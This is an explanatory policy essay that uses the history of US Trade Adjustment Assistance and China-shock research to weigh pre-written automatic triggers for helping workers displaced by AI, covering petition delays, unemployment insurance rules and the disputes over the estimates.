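# Lessons from trade adjustment assistance for timing policy on job losses from AI

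## The question and the background it needs

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which ran from 1962 to 2022, was a United States federal program for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Congress created it alongside new powers to cut tariffs, reasoning that freer trade would make the country richer overall but put some people out of work, and that the government should help those people find new jobs. The program reached few of them, and often late. Its record has become relevant again because artificial intelligence (AI) may have a similar effect, raising total output while eliminating some people's jobs. The question is whether governments should write the rules for helping those people before large job losses appear, so that help starts automatically when they do.

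Bad timing kept about 1,925 workers at the appliance maker Electrolux in Tennessee from getting any TAA benefits, according to the Department of Labor's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2025). By the middle of 2022 the government had certified them for the program, meaning that it accepted foreign trade as a cause of their coming layoffs. But they were still at work on July 1, 2022, when the program's authority to take on new people ran out. In March 2025 the department also held 1,147 petitions, covering 192,296 workers by the petitioners' own estimates, that it could not investigate unless Congress revived the program. Some of those workers would surely have been found ineligible.

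### Job loss and the help available

Displacement is the loss of a job because the work has gone, not because of the worker's conduct. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) counts people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their employer abolished their position or shift. It counted 7.4 million such people between 2023 and 2025, including 3.3 million who had held their jobs for at least three years. These categories don't show the underlying cause. An employer might abolish a position because of imports, new software or a bad year, so a program that helps only people displaced by one cause has to establish that cause some other way. Adjustment programs also aim at a narrower group than all displaced workers. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies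 to support displaced workers*, describes their target as large, lasting losses that fall on an identifiable industry, occupation or place. Job losses that fall on such an identifiable group are a concentrated shock.

Most displaced employees turn first to unemployment insurance (UI), a joint federal-state program that pays temporary benefits to people who lose jobs through no fault of their own. Payroll taxes on employers fund it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Fundamentals of Unemployment Compensation* (2026), UI replaces part of a worker's wage, and claimants must have a record of recent earnings and keep looking for work. Each state sets its own terms within federal law. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but CBPP's *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* lists Arkansas and Florida at 12. Department of Labor figures for the year to July 2026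 show that the average benefit was $492 a week, the average recipient drew it for about 16 weeks, and 36% of recipients used up their entitlement.

UI generally excludes the self-employed, so a freelance illustrator whose clients switch to an image generator would usually have no claim. It also excludes people without a recent earnings history and those who quit without good cause. *How to help workers laid low by trade* (Alden 2016) points out that the program dates from 1935 and suits an economy in which most unemployment comes from temporary recessions. Benefits tide eligible workers over until their old employer, or another in the same industry, starts hiring again. But the program neither requires nor pays for learning a different occupation, which they may need to do when the industry itself is shrinking.

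TAA was meant to fill that gap for one group. A group of workers, or a union, employer or state agency on their behalf, filed a petition with the Department of Labor, which investigated whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the job loss. That requirement is an example of a cause test: a rule that gives help only to workers who can show what caused their job loss. (UI has no equivalent. A claimant does not need to know why the employer cut the job.) Once the department certified the group, each member applied to a state agency for individual benefits. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) sets out what they could get in the program's last years:

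- **Training**, along with case management and help in looking for work.
- **Income support** for people who had exhausted UI and enrolled in training. The weekly payment matched their last UI benefit, and the two together could run for up to 130 weeks.
- **Job search and relocation allowances**, in some cases, for people looking for work outside their local area.
- **Wage insurance**, a later addition, for workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the difference between old and new pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would have received $5,000 a year and reached the cap at the end of the second year.

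The Department of Labor still cannot accept new petitions for trade adjustment assistance (TAA). The *TAA Modernization Act*, a U.S. House bill from March 2026, would bring the program back.

TAA was in force throughout the China shock, the surge of Chinese manufactured exports from the early 1990s to about 2010. Alden notes that imports from low-wage countries rose from 15% to 28% of US imports between 2000 and 2007, and that China accounted for almost all of the increase. Standard trade theory predicts that trade with poorer countries raises the returns to capital and educated workers in a rich country, which has plenty of both. It also predicts that less-skilled workers' wages and job prospects fall, because they now compete with people who earn far less. Everyone can buy cheaper goods. The job losses fell on particular industries and the towns that depended on them. One estimate that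 Leibenluft cites puts these losses at up to 2 million jobs.

### Why governments promise to compensate

The economic argument for compensation grew out of a dispute over Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports. Repeal made bread cheaper but reduced landowners' income. According to the encyclopedia entry *Welfare Economics*, the economist Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that one could call the country better off only by treating everyone affected as equal in some sense, and others in the field thought economists had no justification for doing so. Nicholas Kaldor replied in 1939 with a test that avoids comparing one person's welfare with another's. Under this test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead.

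Suppose, with invented figures, that repeal is worth £10 million to bread buyers and costs landowners £6 million. A transfer of between £6 million and £10 million from buyers to landowners would leave both groups better off, so repeal meets the criterion. John Hicks proposed the same criterion in the same year, and economists now call it the Kaldor-Hicks test. Feldman stresses in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* that the test requires only that the payment be possible. Kaldor considered whether landowners should actually receive anything "a political question".

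Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that when a change makes one good more plentiful and another scarcer, the test can approve both the change and its reversal. For displaced workers, the more important weakness is one Kaldor openly accepted. A tariff cut can pass the test even if the people it hurts receive nothing, so a government's reasons for paying them have to come from outside the test.

One is fairness. When President Kennedy proposed TAA, he argued that people injured by import competition should not have to "bear the full brunt of the impact" of a policy adopted for the nation's benefit. Fred Bergsten, a former White House economic aide, made the same point in 1973 testimony to Congress, which Alden quotes: "Freer trade causes dislocation for a few in order to benefit all." On this view, the country owes something to people whose losses result from its own choice. The argument applies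 less clearly to AI, because private companies make most of the decisions to adopt it and no treaty or tariff schedule marks when a government chose the outcome.

The other reason was political support. Kennedy's promise of adjustment assistance helped him win labor's endorsement in the 1960 campaign, according to Leibenluft, and it gave members of Congress something to offer workers whom lower tariffs would expose to import competition. Such a promise can backfire. By the early 1970s, labor leaders were calling TAA "burial insurance", a small payment for a job the government had declined to protect.

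Kennedy also distinguished adjustment from compensation and said the emphasis was on adjustment. Paying people who are out of work shares the gains from trade more fairly, while retraining them, if it succeeds, adds to those gains because they go on to produce something else.

### What a trigger is

A trigger is a rule that starts, enlarges or ends a policy when a named indicator crosses a threshold. UI already has one. Under a 1970 law, the Extended Benefits program adds 13 or 20 weeks of payments in states with high unemployment after regular UI runs out. The Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* calls it an "automatic expansion" of the regular benefit. The program is inactive when conditions are good, and it paid nothing in any state in fiscal year 2025. The alternative is to wait for a recession and then legislate, as Congress has done nine times since 1958 to create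 temporary extra benefits.

The wording of a trigger determines how fast it works. The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to revise Extended Benefits, would turn the program "on" in a state when its seasonally adjusted unemployment rate averages at least 5.5% over the latest three months of published data. If a state's unemployment rate jumped from 4% to 7% in a single month and stayed there, the three-month average would be 5% after the first month and 6% after the second, so extra benefits would start only once the second month's figures were published. Averaging delays the start of benefits but makes the program less likely to pay out because of one unusual month.

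### The argument under test

Several people who want Congress to prepare for AI now appeal to past delays. Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer who spent his early career building internet platforms, is one of the supporters quoted in the Office of Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). He says of that period that he "watched policy arrive years after the consequences did". Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) grants that the pace and size of job losses from AI are uncertain and holds that this is no excuse for failing to enact help today. A version of the argument that relies on triggers runs as follows:

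1. Concentrated job loss does lasting harm.
2. Help for it comes late.
3. AI may displace workers faster than help can arrive.
4. Rules written in advance, which start help automatically, shorten the delay.

Conclusion: governments should write those rules now.

The first premise would be false if most displaced workers found comparable work within a year or so, or if the places that lost an industry soon replaced it. Ordinary unemployment insurance would then cover most of the damage, and delays in any further help would matter little.

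The measure of lateness here is the response delay, the time from the start of a shock to the first payment or service that reaches the people hit by it. UI often reaches them during that delay, so the claim that help comes late has to concern help beyond UI. The claim would be false if TAA were a badly run exception and comparable programs, in the United States or elsewhere, usually arrived in time to make a difference.

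The premise that job losses from AI will outpace help fails if employers adopt AI slowly enough for existing programs to keep up, or if they cut back mainly by hiring fewer people. A graduate who never gets a first job is harmed but not displaced, so help designed for laid-off workers would not reach her. The evidence in late 2026 supports more than one reading. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026) found that US employers cited AI for 116,175 announced job cuts in the first eight months of the year, about 22% of the total and more than for any other reason. But the August count, 3,462, was the lowest since December. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported in October that widespread unemployment from AI had not happened, even as senators introduced a bill to prepare for it.

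The premise is only that AI *may* eliminate jobs faster than help reaches workers, but that could be enough to support the conclusion. A dormant rule has little downside, so even a modest chance of a fast shock might justify having one. But legislators who write a rule early have to guess what form the job losses will take, and they may pick an indicator that misses them.

That possibility also affects whether triggers shorten the delay at all. A trigger removes the wait for a legislature to act, but not the wait for statistics or the time an agency needs to hire staff and process claims. If those account for most of the delay, a trigger will save little time. A trigger can also fail to fire. If one industry sheds 15,000 jobs in a state with a workforce of 3 million, and every one of those workers stays unemployed, the state's unemployment rate rises by only half a percentage point, say from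 4% to 4.5%, which is still well below a 5.5% threshold. Setting the threshold low enough to catch that case makes a false alarm more likely, meaning that the trigger fires when the harm it is meant to detect is absent.

The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that the help does some good. If a training course leaves people no more employable than before, they gain little from starting it a year earlier.

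## Concentrated and lasting job loss: what the China shock did

Import competition from China eliminated roughly 1.5 to 2 million US manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007, according to *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025). That is between 210,000 and 290,000 jobs a year, while US employers create and eliminate millions of jobs every year. Ordinary turnover is spread across the country, and someone who loses a job can often find a similar one nearby. A concentrated shock removes many similar jobs from the same place, industry or occupation at about the same time. Laid-off workers then compete with each other for the remaining jobs, and local shops and suppliers lose business too.

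A recession, by contrast, cuts employment in most industries and regions at once, and many of the jobs come back when spending recovers. The categories can overlap. The Great Recession of 2007–2009 hit some places much harder than others, and a town that loses its main industry can have a local recession while the national economy grows.

A series of studies since 2013 by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson is the main evidence that concentrated job loss does lasting harm. They tested economists' earlier expectation that imports would do little lasting local damage. Economists had reasoned that if furniture factories closed in Hickory, North Carolina, the workers would move to other industries or cities, and the loss would spread thinly over everyone with similar skills, including service workers in Houston and Miami.

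### How to measure exposure

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) compares places that faced a lot of competition from Chinese imports with places that faced little, because nobody can directly observe which layoffs imports caused. Each place is a commuting zone, a group of counties in which most people both live and work. The continental United States has 722 commuting zones.

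For each manufacturing industry, they divide the growth in imports from China by the initial size of the US market for that industry's products. They then average these figures across industries, weighting each one by its share of the zone's employment at the start of the period:

Exposure of zone i = 100 × Σⱼ [ sᵢⱼ × ΔMⱼ / (Yⱼ + Mⱼ − Xⱼ) ]

Here sᵢⱼ is industry j's share of all jobs in zone i, and ΔMⱼ is the increase in US imports of j's products from China. The denominator is total US purchases of those products, calculated as domestic shipments (Y) plus imports (M) minus exports (X).

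Two invented towns, Ashby and Milton, each have a quarter of their jobs in factories, but Ashby mostly makes furniture and Milton mostly makes paper.

| Industry | Growth in Chinese imports over ten years, as % of the US market | Share of Ashby's jobs | Share of Milton's jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 20 | 20% | 5% |
| Paper | 2 | 5% | 20% |

Ashby's exposure is 0.20 × 20 + 0.05 × 2 = 4.1 percentage points. Milton's is 0.05 × 20 + 0.20 × 2 = 1.4. The study holds the manufacturing share of employment constant, so it compares places like these two. Otherwise it might attribute to China the effects of whatever else was happening to factory towns. Actual exposure between 2000 and 2012 averaged 0.89 points per decade. A zone at the 25th percentile had 0.51 and one at the 75th had 1.17, while the zone around Hickory had 4.4.

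US imports from China can also rise because American demand rises. During a housing boom, people buy more furniture, so Chinese imports go up and domestic factories may hire at the same time. A simple comparison would then make imports look less harmful than they are. Autor and colleagues therefore use an instrument, a second variable that moves with US imports from China but should have no connection to American demand. Their instrument is the growth of Chinese exports to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. Falling costs in China can explain why Chinese furniture sales rose in Germany, but an American housing boom cannot. They recalculate each zone's exposure using those countries' imports from China and the zone's industry mix ten years earlier. They use the result to predict the zone's exposure to US imports from China, and estimate the effects on jobs from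 the predicted part alone.

This method would still mislead if demand shifted the same way in all the rich countries at once, or if China happened to enter industries that were already declining for other reasons. Researchers can check for this partly by testing whether the industries and places that later faced the most competition were already following different trends. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large majority of such tests have found no problem.

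### What happened to employment by 2019

By 2019, the average increase in Chinese competition had lowered the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 1.54 percentage points, which is 55% of the total decline. This figure is the midpoint of two estimates, 1.59 points from federal job counts and 1.49 points from household surveys. The first estimate multiplies a 1.79-point reduction per point of exposure by the average increase in exposure, 0.89 points.

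For every 100 factory jobs a place lost to Chinese competition, it had about 86 fewer jobs in total, relative to its population. This number is also a midpoint, but a much rougher one, between 97 in the job counts and 74 in the household surveys. Both estimates imply that other local employers made up for only a small part of the loss.

The timing of the job losses matters more for the premise than their exact size. China's share of US manufactured imports was 23.4% in 2010 and 23.6% in 2018, so the shock had stopped growing by about 2010, but the damage kept growing. The estimated loss of manufacturing jobs per point of exposure was 1.45 percentage points in 2007, 1.90 in 2015 and 1.79 in 2019. The effect on total employment peaked in 2017 and had barely eased by 2019, nearly a decade after the import surge leveled off and almost two decades after China joined the World Trade Organization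 in 2001.

Personal income per head also lagged, growing 1.76 percentage points less between 2000 and 2019 in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Government transfers made up little of the difference. The 2019 income estimate is only marginally statistically significant, but the estimates for 2014 to 2018 are firmer. Other research that Autor and colleagues cite links the shock to lower marriage rates, more children in poverty and more deaths from drugs and alcohol.

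### Why so few people moved

Autor and colleagues find no statistically clear effect of exposure to Chinese imports on the size of the working-age population. Some net out-migration occurred, but only among immigrants and US-born adults aged 25 to 39. This differs from the textbook account, in which people leave a place that loses its jobs and their leaving brings the local labor market back into balance.

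*Places versus people*, which follows individual workers, reports that people who worked in exposed zones in 2000 became less likely to take a job in another zone than similar people elsewhere. Migration still reduced the workforce in these places, because fewer workers arrived from other parts of the country.

There are several plausible reasons why people stayed. Moving costs money, which people tend to lack when they have just lost income, and many would have had to leave family and friends. House prices fell in shrinking areas, which made it cheaper for renters to stay and harder for owners to sell. The towns where a furniture worker might have looked for similar work were often losing factories too. It is unclear from the evidence how much each reason contributed.

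The two studies differ on total population. The 2021 estimates for working-age adults are negative but imprecise, while the 2025 estimates show exposed zones gaining residents relative to others, mostly after 2010. The studies control for different local characteristics, which may explain some of the gap. Neither finds that enough people left to help those who lost work.

Education made a large difference to how places coped. The Hickory and Raleigh zones, both in North Carolina, were among the most exposed 5%. In 2000, 43% of working-age adults in the Hickory zone had a manufacturing job and about 16% had a bachelor's degree. In the Raleigh zone, 17% worked in manufacturing and 34% had a degree. Across the country, in zones with a below-median share of graduates, total employment fell by 2.47 percentage points per point of exposure. Manufacturing accounted for 1.74 points of that fall, so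 these zones lost other kinds of jobs as well. In zones with more graduates, the employment rate eventually rose with exposure, partly because people left, which reduced the number of residents looking for work.

One explanation is that the industries growing nationally needed graduates, so they expanded where graduates already lived. Another is that some zones specialized in a few industries. A furniture factory buys plywood, screws, adhesives and woodworking machinery, often from firms nearby, so those suppliers lose orders when it closes. Employment appeared to fall more in specialized zones. But for most outcomes Autor and colleagues could not rule out that specialized and diversified zones fared the same, and they call this conclusion tentative.

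### Coal, the Great Recession and Japan

The China shock would be a poor guide to future job losses if it were a one-off, so Autor and colleagues ran similar analyses on two other episodes.

Employment in US coal mining fell from 263,600 in 1979 to 80,400 in 2000, as energy demand and mining technology changed. The employment rate in coal-dependent zones was still depressed in 2006, 26 years after the decline began. Estimates for the longest periods are too imprecise to conclude much from. Pay per worker remained lower through 2019. Population hardly responded for the first two decades or so.

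The decline of coal followed much the same pattern as the China shock on a smaller scale, since only 258 of the 722 commuting zones had any coal jobs in 1980. By 2006, the employment rate had fallen 0.32 percentage points more in a zone among the hardest-hit 5% than in a typical one. By 2019, the China shock had opened a larger gap of about 1.1 points, even in the much less extreme comparison between zones at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

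The Great Recession initially did more damage than the China shock or the decline of coal, but employment rates then rebounded much more. In a zone with average exposure, the recession had lowered the employment rate by about 3.5 percentage points by 2009, and more than two-thirds of that effect had gone by 2016. The recovery then stalled, and the gap was about 1.7 points in 2019. It's unclear how much of this was lasting harm. Many of the hardest-hit places had been growing unusually fast before the crash, possibly because of an unsustainable construction boom. They also gained residents quickly after 2016, which lowers the employment rate even when jobs are increasing.

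A fourth episode suggests that concentrated shocks don't always cause lasting job loss. Between 1975 and 1985, Japanese exports of cars and other durable goods surged. A study by Eriksson and colleagues, which Autor and colleagues cite, found no effect on employment rates in the US zones most exposed to them. The places exposed to East Asian competition in those years had relatively high incomes, many graduates and many patents, unlike most of the places that later competed with China. This fits the contrast between Raleigh and Hickory. However, another study found that the Japanese shock reduced manufacturing employment among Black workers and raised it among white workers.

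Concentrated job loss does lasting harm to places where the affected workers have few other job options, but the evidence of lasting harm is weaker for places where they have more.

### The places recovered and the workers did not

The 2021 study counts jobs and residents in each zone, so it can't show whether the people employed there in 2019 were the same people who had worked there in 2000. *Places versus people* follows the same workers over those 19 years, using unemployment insurance earnings records filed by employers in 43 states and linked to census and tax data.

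Its results are per standard deviation of exposure, and more than a third of manufacturing workers lived in zones with a shock at least that large. The table gives the effect relative to less exposed places. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

| Effect of one standard deviation of exposure | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
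| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Employment rate (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

Exposed places ended up with more jobs than they would otherwise have had, but a smaller share of their residents in work. This can happen if the population grows faster than the number of jobs. For example, if a town goes from 1,000 working-age adults and 700 jobs to 1,045 adults and 721 jobs, it gains 21 jobs but its employment rate falls from 70% to 69%. The effect on the employment rate is statistically significant for 2010 but not for 2019.

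The new jobs went mostly to newcomers. Many had been under 18 in 2000 and entered the workforce a decade or so later, while others were immigrants taking their first recorded job in the United States. The growth was in health care, schools, shops and restaurants, and 62% of the net increase was in jobs that would have ranked in the bottom third nationally by pay in 2000. Former factory workers filled few of these jobs. Moves from manufacturing into other local sectors accounted for less than 15% of the decline in manufacturing employment.

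The effects on the original workers depended on their earlier earnings. Autor and colleagues report that manufacturing workers who started in the bottom third of the pay distribution became much less likely to be employed at all. Those in the middle third also lost employment, and more of them dropped into the bottom third. Workers who began in the top third had essentially caught up with similar people in less exposed places by 2019. Most of the original workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their earnings grew more slowly than they otherwise would have.

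The 86% figure describes employment rates in places, so it does not mean that 86% of laid-off factory workers never worked again. Exposure pushed some manufacturing workers out of employment in the first few years, but by 2019 that effect had become too small to detect statistically. For the average worker, lower pay lasted longer than joblessness. These averages include everyone who had a manufacturing job in an exposed zone, whether or not they lost it. The people who were laid off probably did worse, since earlier research on mass layoffs finds that displaced workers still earn significantly less than similar workers years later.

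Young people not entering manufacturing accounted for 56% of the long-run fall in the industry's employment. Employers didn't replace many of the workers who retired. Help for displaced workers would not have reached the young people who might otherwise have taken those jobs.

The difference between how places and their original workers fared also affects when help should end. By 2013, growth in other sectors had made up for the lost factory jobs. A trigger based on the number of local jobs might have ended assistance then, even though a study running to 2019 found the original workers' earnings still depressed.

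### Objections to the estimates

The method compares places with each other, so it can't measure the effect on the country as a whole. Suppose Chinese imports lowered employment by 3 points in Ashby and raised it by 1 point in Milton. The gap between them would be 4 points, the same as if Ashby had lost 4 points and Milton had been unaffected. The 1.54-point figure is based on the assumption that a place with no exposure would have been unaffected. If trade with China raised employment everywhere by making the country richer, the national loss was smaller.

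Autor and colleagues accept that their estimates are relative and that the country probably gained overall. To see whether any places lost in absolute terms, they count the commuting zones whose relative income loss was larger than the national gain, using several estimates of that gain.

| Assumed national gain | Zones worse off | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% of income (typical trade models) | 223 | 32.8% |
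| 0.44% (double that) | 173 | 15.9% |
| 1.25% (a high estimate of savings from lower prices) | 82 | 6.3% |

The counts are rough because they depend on the marginally significant income estimate for 2019. They also treat each zone as a unit, but low-wage workers lost more than others in the same place, so some people will have been worse off even in zones that gained overall.

Some object that these studies leave out consumers, so the last row of the table gives Jaravel and Sager's estimate that an extra percentage point of import penetration lowered US consumer prices by 1.4%. A comparable estimate for the United Kingdom is about half as large. Those savings were worth having, and they appear to have been spread fairly evenly across income groups. But a furniture worker who lost her job got roughly the same discount as people who kept theirs. The Kaldor-Hicks test allows this because it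 requires only that the winners gain enough to be able to compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

US manufactured imports from China grew by $292 billion between 2000 and 2012, while manufactured exports to China grew by $71 billion, and one study found that those exports had no effect on US manufacturing employment. In Germany, which sold China many cars and machine tools, job growth in exporting regions counteracted the losses elsewhere. A study of French companies found that employment fell when Chinese imports competed with a firm's own products, but not when the imports were goods of the kind the firm buys. Research on the United States similarly finds little sign that industries added jobs because their suppliers faced Chinese competition. Firms that use Chinese parts and materials therefore avoided the damage, but there is no good evidence that they hired enough people to make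 up for the jobs lost elsewhere.

Some economists doubt that China was the main cause. In *The China Shock Revisited*, Bloom, Handley and colleagues (2024) point out that US manufacturing lost about 3 million jobs between the 2001 recession and 2004 and another 2 million in the Great Recession, while Chinese imports rose smoothly. They attribute about a quarter of the manufacturing decline from 1997 to 2007 to China, well below the 55% in the 2021 study, which covers a later period and measures employment relative to population. Autor and colleagues reply to the related claim that automation was responsible by arguing that the places most exposed to automation were mostly not the ones most exposed to China, and that technological change didn't suddenly speed up after 2001. For judging lasting harm, China's share of the national decline matters less than whether exposed places did worse than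 comparable ones, and both teams find that they did on manufacturing jobs.

They disagree about what happened to other jobs. Using confidential Census Bureau records on individual workplaces, Bloom and colleagues find that growth in service jobs offset the manufacturing losses on average. Their estimate for total employment is slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero. About 40% of the manufacturing loss came from workplaces that stayed open but changed their main activity. For example, a plant that used to make products might send production abroad and keep its designers and managers. Government statistics then record all of the plant's jobs as lost to manufacturing, even though some still exist.

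The difference comes from measurement choices. Bloom and colleagues use a newer industry classification and start in 1997, when a full economic census gives more accurate data, whereas most of the earlier work starts around 2000. They say that none of these choices is necessarily right or wrong. So the effect on total local employment up to 2007 is less certain than the 2021 study alone would suggest.

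In reply, *Places versus people* argues that few workers switched sectors along with the jobs. A company might close a plant in the rural South and hire designers or marketing staff in a large city, and the records of individual workers show few people making that move. This is convincing for jobs that changed location, but less so for plants that changed activity on the same site, since some of their staff presumably stayed on. The worker records should include those cases too, but they show few of them, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure. This may be partly because the studies cover different years.

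Researchers disagree less about places like Hickory. Bloom and colleagues find that workplaces switched from manufacturing to services almost exclusively in areas with many graduates. In less-educated areas that depended on factories, including much of the South and Midwest, they find that new service jobs "barely offset" the losses. Autor and colleagues find that less-educated places lost service jobs too.

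## Response delay: how long trade adjustment assistance took to arrive

Some workers got trade adjustment assistance within months of losing their jobs, while others waited years or never got it, depending largely on whether the program's rules already covered them. Even help that came a year or two late could have been useful, because the China shock was still lowering some workers' earnings nearly two decades after it began.

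The response delay has up to four parts. Recognition delay is the time policymakers take to notice the harm, and decision delay is the time a legislature then takes to pass a law. Start-up delay is the time an agency needs to write rules, hire staff and set up payment systems. Claim delay is the time between a person's claim and their first payment or service. When a law already covers the people affected, there is no recognition or decision delay, and often no start-up delay either.

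### Seven years without an approval

Adjustment assistance took eight years to become law. Leibenluft traces the first major proposal to 1954, when David McDonald, president of the United Steelworkers union, put it to President Eisenhower's commission on international economic policy. The commission rejected it by 16 votes to 1. Kennedy, then a senator, introduced a similar bill soon afterwards, but Congress did not pass such a measure until he was president and wanted power to cut tariffs.

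Under the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, trade adjustment allowances and unemployment insurance together could replace up to 75% of a worker's previous wage for a year, with another 26 weeks for people in training. Congress passed the act before the tariff cuts it was worried about, but no petition succeeded until November 1969. Leibenluft counts 26 applications in the first six-plus years and Alden counts 25 petitions, on behalf of thousands of workers, but both report that nobody received any assistance in that period.

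The main obstacle was that workers had to show that a trade agreement had caused the rise in imports, and that those imports were the major cause of their job loss. Suppose a shoe factory closed after losing a third of its sales to imports. Its workers would not have qualified if imports had grown because foreign wages were low rather than because an agreement had cut the tariff. They also would not have qualified if bad management had done more damage than the imports.

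Congress had tightened this wording while negotiating the bill, and the Tariff Commission, which ruled on petitions, interpreted it even more strictly. Leibenluft adds that the White House seems to have neglected the program under both Kennedy and Johnson. After 1969 the commission began interpreting the same law more generously, and both applications and approvals rose. This suggests the commission could have approved some petitions years earlier.

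These seven years are best counted as claim delay, because the law was in force and the commission was accepting petitions. Rules written in advance can still fail, as the 1962 law did because its conditions were too hard to meet.

### The 1974 law and the cuts of 1981

Congress tried again in the Trade Act of 1974. It moved decisions on workers' eligibility to the Department of Labor and dropped the requirement to link imports to a trade agreement. Imports now only had to have "contributed importantly" to the job loss, rather than be its major cause. The department had 60 days to decide each petition. It certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981, more than half of them in 1980.

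The Reagan administration then persuaded Congress to reduce allowances in 1981, proposed abolishing the program, and judged petitions more strictly. Leibenluft gives an approval rate of 81% for 1980 and below 15% for 1981 and 1982. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Information on the 1974 Trade Act Worker Adjustment Assistance Program Certification Process* (1982) that the department denied about 60% of the petitions it investigated in 1980 and about 85% in 1981. The figures for 1980 probably differ because GAO counted petitions and Leibenluft's source counted workers. A petition from a large car plant can cover more people than dozens from small workshops.

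Applications also fell sharply, and one expert thought many people might have wrongly believed that the government had abolished the program. The law therefore covered a worker who lost her job to imports in 1982 and set a deadline for the decision, but she had little chance of approval. Congress stabilized the program with a long-term renewal in 1986. States complained during the 1980s that they had to apply for administrative money every year, which kept them from hiring permanent staff. They would therefore have to recruit again when the next surge came.

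### What a petition had to prove

By the early 2000s the cause test had several routes through it, which GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2004) sets out. Every petition had to show that a significant share of the workforce had lost their jobs or was about to, and that the employer made a physical product. A call center or software company did not qualify. The petition then had to meet one of these conditions:

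- Imports of competing products had risen, the firm's sales or production had fallen, and the imports had contributed importantly to both the fall and the layoffs.
- The firm had moved production abroad.
- The firm supplied parts to, or finished products for, another firm whose workers had already been certified, and met further conditions about how much it depended on that firm.

Under the 2002 law, workers whose factory moved to a country with a US free trade agreement could qualify for assistance based on the move alone. China had no such agreement, so workers whose factory moved there also had to show that competing imports had risen or were likely to. Before the law, the main program did not cover moves abroad, though a separate program covered moves to Canada and Mexico.

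Investigators nearly always began by contacting company officials. If that was not enough, they surveyed the company's customers or looked at data for the whole industry. Workers whose petition failed had 30 days to ask the department to reconsider, or 60 days to appeal to the US Court of International Trade.

### One petition from filing to first payment

GAO followed an actual layoff in which workers petitioned more than three months before their company closed. The last row of the table is an inference that assumes the workers claimed 26 weeks of UI as soon as the company closed and that no federal extension applied.

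| Date | What happened | Days after closure |
|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2002 | Workers' petition filed | −103 |
| March 31, 2003 | Company closes | 0 |
| July 18 | Department of Labor certifies the workers | 109 |
| July 24 | Department informs the state | 115 |
| August 21 | State gets a complete list of workers from the company | 143 |
| September 13 | Deadline for enrolling in training | 166 |
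| About September 29 | UI ends and TAA income support can start | 182 |

The department took 212 days to process the petition, more than five times the legal limit, then 40 days. It waited several more days before telling the state, because it gave members of Congress advance notice of certifications. The state could not write to the workers until the company supplied a full list of them, which took four weeks. By then the workers had at most three weeks to register, choose a course and enroll, or obtain a waiver. Anyone who missed the deadline lost the extended income support.

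So these workers could get their first service almost five months after the closure, and their first TAA payment after about six. Even if the department had worked faster, the payment could not have come much sooner, because TAA income support starts only when UI runs out. Filing early still helped, because if they had petitioned on the day the company closed and every step had taken as long, the state would have received their names about nine weeks after their UI ended.

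This case was slower than most, but its problems were common. GAO surveyed the 50 states about what at least occasionally caused people to miss the training deadline. Late worker lists were a cause in 27 states, and workers' own delays in coming forward were a cause in 37, according to the states' responses. Officials told GAO that people often needed time to get over the shock of losing a job. In one North Carolina layoff of 120 people, 20 came to the job center only after their deadline passed.

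Large layoffs made this harder, especially in rural areas with few staff. After one in Maine, local officials gave workers waivers in bulk because they could not assess everyone in time. Lack of money could also delay workers who had cleared every other step. At some point between fiscal years 2001 and 2003, 19 states stopped enrolling workers in training because they were short of funds for it.

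### Processing times

From 1974, the law gave the Labor Department 60 days to decide a petition. The limit dropped to 40 days in November 2002. The department's average time has sometimes been above the limit and sometimes below it.

| Period | Average days to decide a petition | Legal limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2002 | 107 | 60 |
| Fiscal year 2003, after the limit changed | 38 | 40 |
| Fiscal years 2004–2006 | 32 | 40 |
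| 2008 | 37 | 40 |
| Quarter after the May 2009 expansion | 153 | 40 |

The figure for 2004–2006 comes from testimony by GAO (2007). The figure for 2008 is an estimate from *Trade Adjustment Assistance Update* (2015) by the National Employment Law Project (NELP), a workers' advocacy group. Individual times varied a lot around the averages. Even after the improvement in 2003, the department decided only 62% of petitions within 40 days.

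That improvement shows that an agency can speed up without a simpler test. The department gave its staff a timetable for each step and brought in more contractors. But the improvement did not last through the 2009 surge, when Congress expanded the program during a deep recession.

GAO's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* (2012) describes what went wrong after Congress passed the expansion in February 2009. The new rules took effect on May 18, and the Labor Department received more than three times as many petitions that quarter as in the one before. About 500 came from people who had withdrawn an earlier petition to refile under the more generous rules. Investigators could now certify workers under 17 categories, up from 7, and the new cases involving services were often difficult because one employer's staff might be spread over many places. Investigators also had to contact foreign companies,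 which had no legal obligation to answer.

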